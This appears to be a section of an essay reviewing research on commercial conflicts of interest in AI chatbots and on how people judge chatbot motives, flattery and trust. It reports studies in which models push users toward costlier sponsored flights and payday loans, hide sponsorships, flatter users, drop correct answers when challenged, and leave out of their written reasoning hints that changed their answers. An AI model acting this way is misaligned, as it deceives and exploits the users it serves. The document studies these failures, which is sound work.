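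### "Ads in AI Chatbots?"

Payment from a third party creates a more direct conflict of interest. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models from seven families handle such a conflict. In their main experiments, the chatbot is deployed by a flight-booking company that earns extra commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encourages the chatbot to favour those airlines but doesn't require it to. The sponsored flights cost much more than the alternatives, so the chatbot has to choose between saving the user money and earning the company more commission.

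The researchers identified seven types of conflict, drawing on US rules against deceptive advertising and on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers try to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. They ran each combination of model, reasoning setting and user background 100 times. In the flight experiments, they picked the sponsors at random so that a model's bias toward particular airlines would not distort the results.

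| Conflict | What would favour the company | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Two equivalent products, one sponsored and dearer | Recommending the dearer one | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The user asks to buy from a company that isn't a sponsor | Bringing up a sponsored alternative | Every model sometimes did, GPT-5.1 in 88% of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them |
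| The chatbot describes both products | Lying about them or flattering the sponsor's | The researchers detected no lies, but Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsor's flight more favourably about 95% of the time |
| The user might be wary of a sponsored product | Leaving out the sponsorship | On average, 65% of answers that brought up the sponsored flight left it out |
| The sponsored product has a drawback, here its price | Leaving out the drawback | On average, 21% of those answers left out the price |
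| The chatbot can do a task that a sponsor also offers to do | Sending the user to the sponsor | Every model tried to solve the user's maths problem, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a study service in 47% of answers |
| The sponsor's service is likely to harm the user | Recommending it | Nine of ten models recommended payday loans to users in financial trouble at least 60% of the time |

In the first test, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the more expensive flight 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Claude 4.5 Opus was also the exception in the payday-loan test, recommending the lender in at most 1% of answers. But when it brought up a sponsored flight, it failed to mention the sponsorship about 98% of the time. Users would therefore rarely have learned of the conflict of interest, even from the chatbot that most often put their interests first.

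On average, models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off. The requests included details, such as an occupation, from which a model could infer this. The rate was 64.1% for privileged users and 48.6% for disadvantaged users. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. When models reasoned before answering, the rate rose by 17.5 points for privileged users and fell by 9.0 points for disadvantaged users, though the fall was within the margin of error.

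One defence of this pattern is that a high fare hurts a rich traveller less. Wu and colleagues examined the trade-off by stating the user's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and the company's commission, from 1% to 20%. Then they described each model's choices with a formula much like the joint reward in Oktar and colleagues' model:

chatbot's utility = β × user's utility + γ × company's utility

The user's utility falls as the fare takes up more of her wealth, and the company's rises with its commission. The weights β and γ measure how strongly a model responds to each. Most models responded to the cost to the user, but their response to the size of the commission was less consistent. They also had a moderate or strong tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, apart from the effects of either amount. This tendency may have been so strong that a larger commission could make little difference.

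A bigger bonus might tempt a broker, but many of these models seem simply to have followed the suggestion in the prompt, though somewhat less when the cost to the user was high. A user of such a chatbot would find it more useful to know that the suggestion exists than how much the company earns.

When the user had only enough money for the cheaper ticket, models still recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. When she could afford neither, they recommended the more expensive one 31.5% of the time.

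The researchers also instructed models to act only for the customer, only for the company, or for both equally. Most models shifted in the expected direction, though many stopped well short of putting the customer first. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, with extended reasoning turned off, recommended it much less often than before under all three instructions. None of these three models simply followed the deployer's wishes, so the choice of model matters as well as the instructions.

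These were simulations with scripted requests and no real purchases. The sponsors' influence came entirely through the prompt, but a company could also train a preference into a model. The flights differed mainly in price, although real travellers also care about departure times. Developers have since replaced several of the models, so the individual rates may be out of date. Even so, the spread from 28% to 83% is a good reason not to assume that one chatbot behaves like another.

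### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its plans for advertising in January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It promised that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that ads would always be separate from answers and clearly labelled. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company would not accept money to influence answers, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

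The first ads in ChatGPT appeared in the United States on February 9, for adults using the free version or the cheapest subscription, Go. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier responses to ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. The system that selects ads runs separately from the one that writes answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

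Advertising in ChatGPT has grown quickly. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI at first kept ads out of conversations about health and other sensitive subjects. In August it began to allow some health and finance ads, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, and by then it had changed its ad rules four times since March. Some businesses can now also pay to promote their own chatbots, called "Sponsored Business Agents", inside ChatGPT. A user who opens one is still in ChatGPT but is talking to the seller's representative.

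In October, OpenAI still promised that ads don't influence answers, as Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* noted. In November, it dropped a related assurance about shopping. OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* used to say that product results were selected independently and not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". Now OpenAI says only that product results are not ads, and explains how ChatGPT selects them. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Product Results May Be Influenced By OpenAI Partnerships* called the change substantial. AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* gave what it called the cynical reading, that OpenAI is leaving room for marketing partnerships to affect recommendations.

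The new wording doesn't show that any partner has influenced a result. OpenAI's listed factors for choosing products, such as price, reviews and its own product policies, don't include payment. But shoppers no longer have the company's word that partnerships play no part, and the promise about ads doesn't cover every kind of commercial arrangement.

OpenAI also has a financial reason to bring ads closer to answers. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S* reports Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze's finding that a US visit from a ChatGPT ad brought the advertiser $0.89 in revenue, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. The $0.89 figure is uncertain because one advertiser accounted for most of the ChatGPT revenue. In Kommersant's *ChatGPT не дружит с рекламной выручкой*, Schulze says ChatGPT's unpaid recommendations work much better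 than its ads. He thinks integrating ads more deeply into the answers could make the ads more effective but would risk users' trust.

An ad can affect an answer even if nobody instructs the chatbot to favour the advertiser. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) reports that researchers gave 12 models medical cases, with or without a clearly labelled drug ad just before the case. The models selected the advertised drug 48% of the time with the ad and 35% without it. The ads did not lead them to recommend more treatments that lacked evidence, so a doctor reading one of the answers might see nothing wrong with it. Ads can't affect ChatGPT's answers in this way if its answering system never receives them, so the separation that OpenAI describes is important, but users can't inspect it.

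In February, Anthropic said it would keep its chatbot Claude free of ads, and Google had no plans for ads in Gemini, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans*. By then, Google's AI Mode for search, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus already carried ads, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* AdExchanger reported that Amazon has since started letting brands pay to influence relevant AI search results.

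### Asking the chatbot about its interests

A suspicious user might ask the chatbot whether anyone has paid for its recommendation. A broker knows whether he earns a commission, but a chatbot may have no information about its company's contracts. Its answers about itself come from its training, its instructions and whatever it can look up. A company that has a sponsor can also instruct the chatbot not to discuss the arrangement.

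Even a chatbot with no such instruction may leave out what affected its answer. In the drug-ad experiment, the models mentioned the ad as part of their reasoning in only 30% of responses. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

A chatbot's denial that it has a sponsor is weak evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one chatbot in five has a sponsor, and that 90% of sponsored chatbots and 99% of the others deny having one. A denial then lowers the probability of a sponsor only from 20% to about 19%. An admission would raise it to 71%, but only because false admissions are so rare in this example. A sycophantic chatbot may agree with a user who insists that somebody must be paying. If chatbots without a sponsor gave in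 as often as sponsored ones confessed, an admission would leave the probability at 20%.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by changing the interest and checking whether the answer changes. The drug-ad researchers removed the ad, and Wu and colleagues changed which airlines were sponsors. Someone using a commercial chatbot usually sees only one version of its answer, with whatever interests are already behind it.

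## What motives people see in chatbots and what their trust rests on

Users of a commercial chatbot seldom find out which interests lie behind its answers, so their motive check depends on which motives they assume. Communication researchers have two main accounts of how people judge machines, and these predict different assumptions.

### Neutral instruments or social partners

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Pennsylvania State University, uses the term "machine heuristic" for a mental shortcut. People who use it assume, usually without noticing, that machines are precise and have no opinions or feelings, so whatever they produce must be accurate and unbiased. Cues such as a robotic voice can trigger the shortcut. In a 2019 experiment by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim, people who strongly believed that machines are neutral were more willing to give credit-card details to an automated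 travel agent than to a human one. Unlike a human agent, software presumably can't be tempted to misuse the number.

Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon thought that people treat computers much as they treat one another, an account usually called "computers are social actors". *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) reviews experiments in which Nass and his colleagues repeated well-known studies of social behaviour with a computer in place of one of the people. For example, users rated a computer more kindly when that computer asked for their opinion than when a different one did. The users knew that computers have no feelings to hurt, and they denied being polite to one. Nass and Moon concluded that a few human-like features, such as using words and taking turns, trigger social habits before people consider whether those habits make sense.

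The evidence that people respond socially to computers may not carry over to every machine. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent replication with familiar desktop computers that found narrower evidence of social responses, perhaps because the machines were no longer novel. People can still apply some social habits to AI agents. In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, 500 participants allocated resources to people and AI agents that had supposedly estimated numbers of dots. They favoured those whose choices matched their own, in much the same way for both. The experiment doesn't show that participants thought the AI agents wanted anything, since people can favour whoever agrees with them without wondering why.

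The two accounts differ on what motive a user will see. Suppose a chatbot recommends a credit card. A user who relies on the machine heuristic sees no motive. She treats the recommendation like a calculation and has no reason to ask what anyone gains from it. A user who responds to the chatbot socially forms an impression of its intentions, as she would with a new acquaintance, and may find it eager to help or a bit pushy. She can check this apparent motive, but it may have nothing to do with the bank that pays the chatbot's owner.

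The two accounts also predict different reactions to misconduct and flattery. If people rely on the machine heuristic, they should see little malice in a machine that harms someone, and should take a chatbot's praise as impartial. If they respond socially, they should suspect malice much as they would in a person, and praise should make them feel that the chatbot is on their side. The same user may do both, trusting a chatbot's arithmetic because it is a machine and its sympathy because it seems like a person.

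Neither habit naturally leads people to think about the company. In 2000, Sundar and Nass tested whether people who respond socially to a computer are thinking of its programmer. They told some users that they were dealing with a computer and others that it was a programmer, though the interaction was the same. The two groups responded differently, which suggests that the computer group did not have a programmer in mind. They might still have thought of one if given a reason.

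### Anger at a biased algorithm

If people see less motive in machines than in one another, they should be less angry when a machine does something wrong. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) tested this in eight main studies of hiring discrimination, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In several studies, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers because women received low ratings at the first stage of selection. Some read that a human resources specialist had given the ratings, and others that a self-learning algorithm had. They then said, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the specialist or algorithm was sexist, was prejudiced, disliked women and did not want to hire women for highly skilled jobs.

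In one study with 770 American participants, these ratings averaged 75 for the specialist and 59 for the algorithm. Outrage at the discrimination followed the same pattern, at 73 and 61. After the researchers controlled for how prejudiced each seemed, outrage no longer differed significantly between the person and the algorithm. The researchers had enlarged the sample after an initial 240 participants showed no significant difference in outrage, but five replications in the same paper, some smaller and some larger, also found people less outraged by algorithms.

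Part of this fits the machine heuristic well. In another of the studies, participants rated the algorithm about twice as objective as the specialist (51 against 25). But a rating of 59 for prejudice is on the "agree" side of the scale, so participants didn't regard the algorithm as free of motive. Some may have meant only that its results were biased, since people can call an algorithm sexist without thinking it dislikes anyone.

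Because a statistical link between perceived motive and anger doesn't establish that one causes the other, the researchers ran a study with 783 people in which they varied what participants were told about the algorithm's makers. One version described a software company that was hostile to women and paid men more, and another described a company founded by women that paid both sexes the same.

| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice (1–7) | Outrage (1–7) |
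|---|---|---|
| A human specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, makers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from an egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

Once participants knew that the algorithm's makers were sexist, they saw it as being as prejudiced as the human specialist and were just as outraged. This is encouraging for the motive check because it suggests that people can see a maker's motives in a machine. But the experimenters had to tell participants about the makers, in a short paragraph that left little doubt about their character. Bigman and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the anger may have been at the sexist company itself, which would have affected how participants judged everything connected with it.

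When the researchers made the algorithm seem more human by describing it as developing its own tastes and opinions, ratings of its prejudice rose from 46 to 60, but outrage stayed at 52. They suggest that people also trust and forgive a human-like machine more, which cancelled out the extra anger. If so, users who attribute more of a mind to a chatbot may see more motives in it without becoming more guarded.

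Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew most about AI showed the largest difference between their anger at a person and their lower anger at an algorithm. They may have understood that algorithms pick up bias from data, which would make that difference reasonable. Bigman and colleagues say it is not necessarily a mistake.

The company can benefit from the difference. In a study of 225 men, participants rated the company's liability for intentional discrimination at 67 when a person had discriminated and 49 when an algorithm had. But in another study, participants were about equally outraged at the company whether a person or an algorithm had discriminated, and they disliked its use of an algorithm before they heard about any discrimination.

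*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found the opposite pattern in four studies with 1,252 people. Participants thought sexism motivated an algorithm more than it motivated a human who discriminated in the same way. Bigman worked on both projects. The direction of the difference apparently depends on details of the case or the method, so it is risky to assume that people always see less motive in a machine.

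Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026), in *When AI is sexist*, showed people in Türkiye and the United States invented news reports about AI systems or human experts discriminating against women. In both countries, participants saw the AI systems as less of a threat to women than the human experts. Whichever report they had read, they were about equally willing to support women's equal treatment through actions such as donating, protesting or signing a petition. The researchers did not ask about motives, so the results can't show whether AI seemed less threatening because it seemed less ill-intentioned.

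These studies of discrimination are limited evidence about chatbots. Bigman and colleagues' algorithm scored job applications and never spoke to the people who judged it, whereas a chatbot talks directly to the person it might mislead. People may also find a commercial motive much easier to suspect than prejudice, because most have used programs that try to sell them something, while a program that dislikes women is hard to imagine.

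### Ability, integrity and benevolence

People can trust a speaker in one respect and not in another. In 1995 the management researcher Roger Mayer and two colleagues divided the basis of trust into ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is close to competence, and integrity means keeping to acceptable principles, such as honesty. A broker who knows every credit card on the market and never lies could still lack benevolence. He could steer customers toward the card that pays him by answering only the questions they ask.

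When people check a speaker's motives, they are mainly judging benevolence, though a strong enough incentive also tests the speaker's integrity. But a user who says she trusts a chatbot may mean only that it usually gets things right.

Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that people trust chatbots differently from how they trust industrial machines. Factory operators are trained, know what a machine is for and learn how reliable it is by watching it work. Chatbots give advice in conversation, as people do, so users may come to feel that a chatbot "knows" or "cares". Gulati and Oliver propose that users should think of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose objectives the deploying organisation sets. This would rightly direct attention to the organisation's objectives, but Gulati and Oliver have not tested whether it improves anyone's judgment. It could also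 make users too suspicious of chatbots that put users first, since models differ widely in how far they favour a sponsor.

Mao and colleagues measured the three kinds of trust separately in July 2026. They asked 270 American Reddit users to install a browser extension that displayed an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant only summarised the post for some participants, and also listed topics and checked facts for others. Half the participants also saw a brief explanation of why it had produced its output. All participants then rated the assistant's intelligence, how human it seemed, and whether it was able, honest and concerned for their interests.

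Participants who saw three functions noticed that the assistant did more, but neither the extra functions nor the explanation reliably raised any kind of trust. Comparing participants' ratings with one another gave more interesting results.

| Kind of trust | Average rating (1–7) | Link with perceived intelligence | Link with seeming like a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
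| Integrity | 4.81 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Benevolence | 4.14 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The links show how much two ratings rose together, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), when the other perception stayed the same. For example, people who rated the assistant's intelligence one standard deviation higher tended to rate its ability 0.65 standard deviations higher. Seeming like a person was clearly linked only to benevolence.

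Both accounts of how people judge machines could therefore be partly right. People seem to judge a chatbot's ability by how intelligent it appears, and they seem more likely to credit it with good intentions when they see it as something like a person. If that tendency is common, a company could make its chatbot seem more benevolent by giving it more personality, without changing whose interests it serves.

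But Mao and colleagues' design can't establish that. They collected all the ratings in one survey after participants had used the assistant, so trusting it may have made it seem more intelligent or more like a person. Judging something intelligent is also nearly the same as judging it able, which may explain why that link was the strongest. The assistant displayed prewritten text and held no conversation, which may be why participants rated it only 2.61 out of 7 for seeming like a person.

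The average benevolence rating of 4.14 is close to the middle of the scale. Participants who thought the assistant had mixed motives would choose the middle, but so would those who thought it had none or found the question odd. A rating scale can't distinguish these possibilities, and the difference matters a great deal for the motive check.

Large public surveys have the same difficulty. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Respondents had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety and ethics. In a US survey by Gallup and Bentley University the same year, 31% of respondents trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly.

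Those two surveys asked different populations different questions, so they don't show that people trust AI more than the companies behind it. "AI" also covers far more than chatbots, and most businesses that use AI don't make it. A better survey would ask the same people about a particular chatbot and its maker, with separate questions on whether each is competent and whether each has their interests at heart.

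### Distrust of human advisers

Some people may trust AI because they have lost trust in other people. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They suggest that people who find human advisers biased or unreliable transfer their trust to AI, which seems neutral or more competent by comparison. This fits the machine heuristic, since a source without motives looks most attractive to people who suspect the motives of others.

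In each of 30 situations, 55 students at a Colombian university chose a guide from among an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest. Some situations were factual, such as finding out when the light bulb was invented, and others were emotional or moral, such as wanting revenge on somebody. Students chose adults 35% of the time, AI 28% and peers 25%. In a group of nine mostly factual situations, they chose AI 74% of the time.

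The researchers then used machine learning to predict who would choose AI in three of the situations where it was popular. Students who had earlier reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it, but the predictions were poor. Given a pair of students, only one of whom chose AI, the models assigned that student the higher probability of choosing it 54% to 63% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

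The paper emphasizes average precision, a more flattering measure on which the models scored between 0.86 and 0.88 out of 1. But even guessing scores well on that measure when most people choose AI. Some of the patterns may also be due to chance, because the study had 55 students and many possible predictors.

Even a stronger correlation wouldn't show that distrust of people causes anyone to turn to AI, because the researchers didn't vary the students' trust in other people to see whether their choices changed. They also didn't separate distrust of people's motives from doubts about their knowledge. A student who would rather ask ChatGPT than a priest about the light bulb might trust the priest's motives but doubt that he knows the answer.

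If deferred trust exists, it could make the motive check give the wrong result. A user who turns to a chatbot to get away from salespeople can see the salespeople's interests but not those of the chatbot's owner. She may trust the chatbot more than them only because its owner is not in the conversation.

### Flattery and moral trust

Flattery from a person can make us wonder what he wants, but we may be less suspicious when it comes from a computer. In a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Nass, praise from a computer raised users' opinion of it even when the experimenters had told them the praise was unrelated to their performance.

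Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effect of sycophantic chatbots in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being in one of four personal disputes. The disputes came from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the person telling the story was in the wrong. Participants read an AI's reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In another experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and unacceptable.

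Participants trusted the flattering chatbot more in both experiments. Their confidence in its performance was 6% higher after the imagined disputes and 8% higher after the live chats, and their moral trust in it was 6% and 9% higher, respectively. They were also about 13% more inclined to use it again, which is what its developer would want. After the live chats, users of the flattering chatbot felt 25% more in the right than users of the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

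The moral trust score in these experiments combined ratings of several qualities, including truthfulness, integrity, considerateness and goodwill (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). It mixes integrity with benevolence, so it can't show whether users thought the flattering chatbot was more honest, kinder or both. If they thought it was more honest, they had little reason to, because in the imagined disputes it defended people whom the forum had found to be at fault.

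Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the earlier version of the paper, they mentioned objectivity about as often when the chatbot was critical. The side the chatbot took therefore seems to have had little effect on whether people saw it as objective, as one would expect if they relied on the machine heuristic. In another experiment, flattery had more influence on people who thought their adviser was objective.

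In that experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people the same AI-written replies but told some participants that another person had written them. Participants trusted the supposed person more than the AI, by about 0.6 points for performance trust and 1.1 for moral trust on scales from 0 to 7. But the flattering replies changed their judgment of the dispute, and their willingness to make amends, about as much whether they believed the source was a person or an AI.

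The social account explains why flattery raised trust, and the machine heuristic explains why users could mistake the flattery for an impartial view. The experiment with the two labels doesn't decide between them, because the speaker labeled as a person was a stranger with nothing obvious to gain. To test the motive check, the researchers would have needed a flatterer with an interest in the outcome, such as a salesman, and a chatbot whose owner had the same interest.

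The experiments compared flattery only with disapproval. They included no neutral adviser because the researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the difference in trust may therefore reflect resentment of a chatbot that told users they were wrong, and a chatbot that defended users may have gained little trust by doing so.

### Higher ratings, same donations

Cheng and colleagues also compared how often chatbots and people side with users, but most of their human replies came from Reddit. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that people on Reddit tend to be argumentative. In their closer comparison, a chatbot and ordinary people received similar instructions and gave advice in live text chats.

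Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some participants discussed the donation with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. After exclusions, the study had 572 people, including the human advisers.

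| | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 |
| Rating for sycophancy (1–7) | 5.68 | 4.81 |
| Conversations in which the adviser affirmed the participant's plan | 87% | 47% |
| Average donation suggested, where the adviser named one | £36.70 | £35.90 |
| Average donation chosen | £25.80 | £28.30 |

People who received no advice gave £30.40 on average. None of the differences between the three groups' donations was statistically significant.

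Participants thus found the chatbot both more sycophantic and more trustworthy. They evidently didn't take its agreement as a warning sign. The more sycophantic they found an adviser, human or AI, the less they felt it had tried to manipulate them. But the sycophancy questions covered only whether the adviser had agreed with their initial plan and reassured them about it. An adviser may agree because the plan is sensible, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean participants noticed flattery.

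We can't learn what motives they saw from the trustworthiness score either. One question asked whether the adviser "was loyal to me and had motives that were in my best interest", but the researchers averaged the answers with ratings of honesty, competence and effort. The effort ratings could have raised the chatbot's score, because it wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, against 65 from the human advisers, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions.

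That may explain why Maier and colleagues' participants trusted the AI more, while Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the supposed person more. Cheng and colleagues used the same text for both sources, so only the label could affect trust. In Maier and colleagues' study, each adviser wrote its own replies, and the chatbot's were longer and better argued. People may lose some trust in an adviser because it is an AI, then regain it when they read its replies.

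The donations show why researchers need to measure reliance separately from trust. If trust translated directly into action, the more trusted adviser should have had more effect on what people gave. But the experiment doesn't show that participants ignored the chatbot. When the human and AI advisers suggested an amount, it was nearly the same, so participants who followed either one would have given similar amounts. And when an adviser endorses what someone already plans to give, following the advice and ignoring it lead to the same donation.

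When the researchers asked the chatbot's model directly how much it would donate, its answer was the whole £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversation it suggested much less, apparently because it adapted to what participants wanted. If it had argued for the full amount, participants would have had a real choice between following its advice and rejecting it, though they might have trusted it less.

The chatbot may still have had an effect, even though the difference was not statistically significant. People who talked to it gave £4.60 less on average than people who had no advice, and the margin of error runs from about £10 less to about £1 more. A difference this small could matter if millions of people asked chatbots how much to give.

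Trust ratings poorly predicted influence in both teams' experiments. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but were swayed just as much. Maier and colleagues' participants trusted the AI more, but their donations hardly differed. An experimenter can find out whether people rely on a chatbot's advice only by having it recommend something they were not already going to do and seeing whether they do it.

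## Why fluency, warmth and disinterest mean less in a machine

Participants in Maier and colleagues' study trusted a chatbot that wrote longer and better-argued replies than the human advisers did. Judging human advisers by how well they explain things often makes sense, because a broker who can clearly explain how six credit cards differ has probably studied them. A chatbot can explain them just as clearly when its facts are wrong, so its clarity is weaker evidence that it is right.

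### Costly and cheap signals

In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi worked out that a cue of this kind is good evidence of a quality if it is harder to produce without that quality. Effort alone isn't enough, because a cue that is equally hard for everyone to produce doesn't distinguish those who have the quality from those who don't.

Suppose half of all brokers know the card market well. Writing a comparison of cards to suit one customer takes a knowledgeable broker an hour and an ignorant one ten hours, and it brings in business worth three hours' work. Only the knowledgeable brokers will bother, so a customer who receives a comparison can be confident that her broker knows the market. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. If software then lets any broker produce the comparison in a minute, they will all send one, and the chance that her broker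 knows the market goes back to 50%, which is called a pooling equilibrium. The comparison may be as well written as before, but it no longer helps her choose a broker.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found a change like this on Freelancer.com, where people compete for coding jobs by naming a price and writing a short proposal. Before language models were widely used, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26. For jobs posted after late March 2024, it helped only as much as a cut of $11 to $15. Tailored proposals had also stopped predicting whether the worker would complete the job. In a simulated market where proposals carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

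A cue can even come to indicate the opposite of what it used to. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). Among papers apparently written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers that showed signs of AI help, they were less likely to. These are correlations, and software for detecting AI writing makes mistakes. But an editor who still takes complex prose as a sign of careful work may now be favouring some of the weaker papers.

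In both cases the reader was judging a person who may have used a machine to write. A chatbot's user has no such person to judge and wants to know whether the answer is right.

### Honest non-signals

Maynard distinguishes honest non-signals, such as a chatbot's real but uninformative fluency, from ordinary signals that take little effort to send, such as an advertisement that calls a product "the best". Shoppers discount that claim because anyone could make it, the advertiser obviously wants a sale, and everybody gets the same words. Users lack these reasons to discount a chatbot's answer, because it looks as though it took effort, comes from a source with no visible stake, and addresses their own question.

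Fluency is informative in people because it is hard to speak smoothly and coherently about a complex subject without understanding it. People also tend to hesitate when they are unsure. A language model repeatedly predicts what text is likely to come next, which produces well-formed sentences whether or not they are true, and a chatbot has no natural equivalent of hesitation. If Maynard is right, users should give polish almost no weight when judging whether a particular answer is correct.

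Staying warm toward someone takes attention and patience, so sustained warmth from a person suggests that they care. Developers train chatbots to give answers people like, and generating one more friendly sentence takes almost no computation. A user therefore can't infer from a chatbot's warmth that its advice will serve her interests.

Deference also means less in a machine, Mishra (2026) argues in *Honest Non-Signals*, citing an exchange with Claude. In a well-known optical illusion, two equal circles look unequal. Mishra showed Claude a version he had altered so that one circle was larger, and Claude correctly said that they differed. When he asked whether this wasn't the famous illusion, Claude apologised and said the circles were the same size. A person who backs down like this may have noticed a mistake. Mishra thinks Claude apologised only because apologies often follow challenges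 in its training data, so the apology was no evidence that the first answer was wrong.

A human adviser also has to spend time thinking about your circumstances to tailor an answer to them, which is why employers on Freelancer.com used to value tailored proposals. A chatbot tailors every answer, so users can't take the tailoring as a sign of special care.

Disinterest is most convincing in a person who has given something up. A broker who refuses commissions loses income, so customers can reasonably conclude that he puts them first. A chatbot that earns no commission has given up nothing, and Maynard argues that its lack of self-interest shows only that it has no interests, which is not a reason to trust it. Oktar and colleagues' model leads to the same conclusion.

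Maynard hypothesizes that people accept a chatbot's answer because their vigilance, which works by detecting reasons to doubt, detects none. He compares this to a healthy immune system meeting a germ it has no template for. He thinks even a perfectly accurate chatbot could do harm this way, if its users stopped evaluating what they read and carried that habit over to less reliable sources.

### An imagined speaker

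Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, agrees that the cues have lost their meaning but differs on what users do. People can examine a human source's interests, reputation and track record, but a chatbot's answer gives them little to examine beyond its manner. Kubsch thinks people still check the source by imagining a speaker, or persona, and judging that instead. They base the persona on the answer's tone and confidence and on their own idea of an expert. He calls source vigilance "misemployed" rather than "unemployed".

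Two users could therefore read the same paragraph and reach opposite verdicts without examining the claim. One who thinks of science as certain and technical may imagine an authority she has no right to question. Another, from a community that scientists have harmed, may imagine someone to distrust. A third may have learned that careful scientists admit uncertainty, and so be suspicious of an answer that is confident throughout.

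Maynard's and Kubsch's accounts make different predictions. If vigilance simply has nothing to act on, as Maynard suggests, people with very different ideas about experts should accept a fluent answer about equally often. If people judge a persona, as Kubsch suggests, those ideas should affect their verdicts. Kubsch also predicts, but hasn't tested, that when users can't assess a claim themselves, well-calibrated ones will look elsewhere or leave the question open, while others will rely on the persona. Mao and colleagues' participants judged an AI assistant more benevolent when it seemed more like a person, which fits Kubsch's account. But the result doesn't rule out Maynard's, because he also allows that warmth and apparent competence may trigger judgments suited to people.

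Kubsch also answers the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that people are hard to fool. Kubsch accepts this for human speakers, who eventually lose their reputations if they are confidently wrong. He argues that training gives a chatbot the manner of a trustworthy speaker without that accountability. He overstates this a little, since a company whose chatbot is often wrong can lose customers. Still, those losses depend on the chatbot's overall performance, and a single wrong answer may cost the company nothing.

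### Does polish make claims more believable?

People are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to process. Maynard cites a 2015 study by Lisa Fazio and colleagues in which this happened even when participants knew better, and a 2017 study in which warnings did not remove the effect. But these experiments made statements easier to process by repeating them. A chatbot's well-written sentences are usually new to the reader, so the argument needs evidence that good prose has a similar effect.

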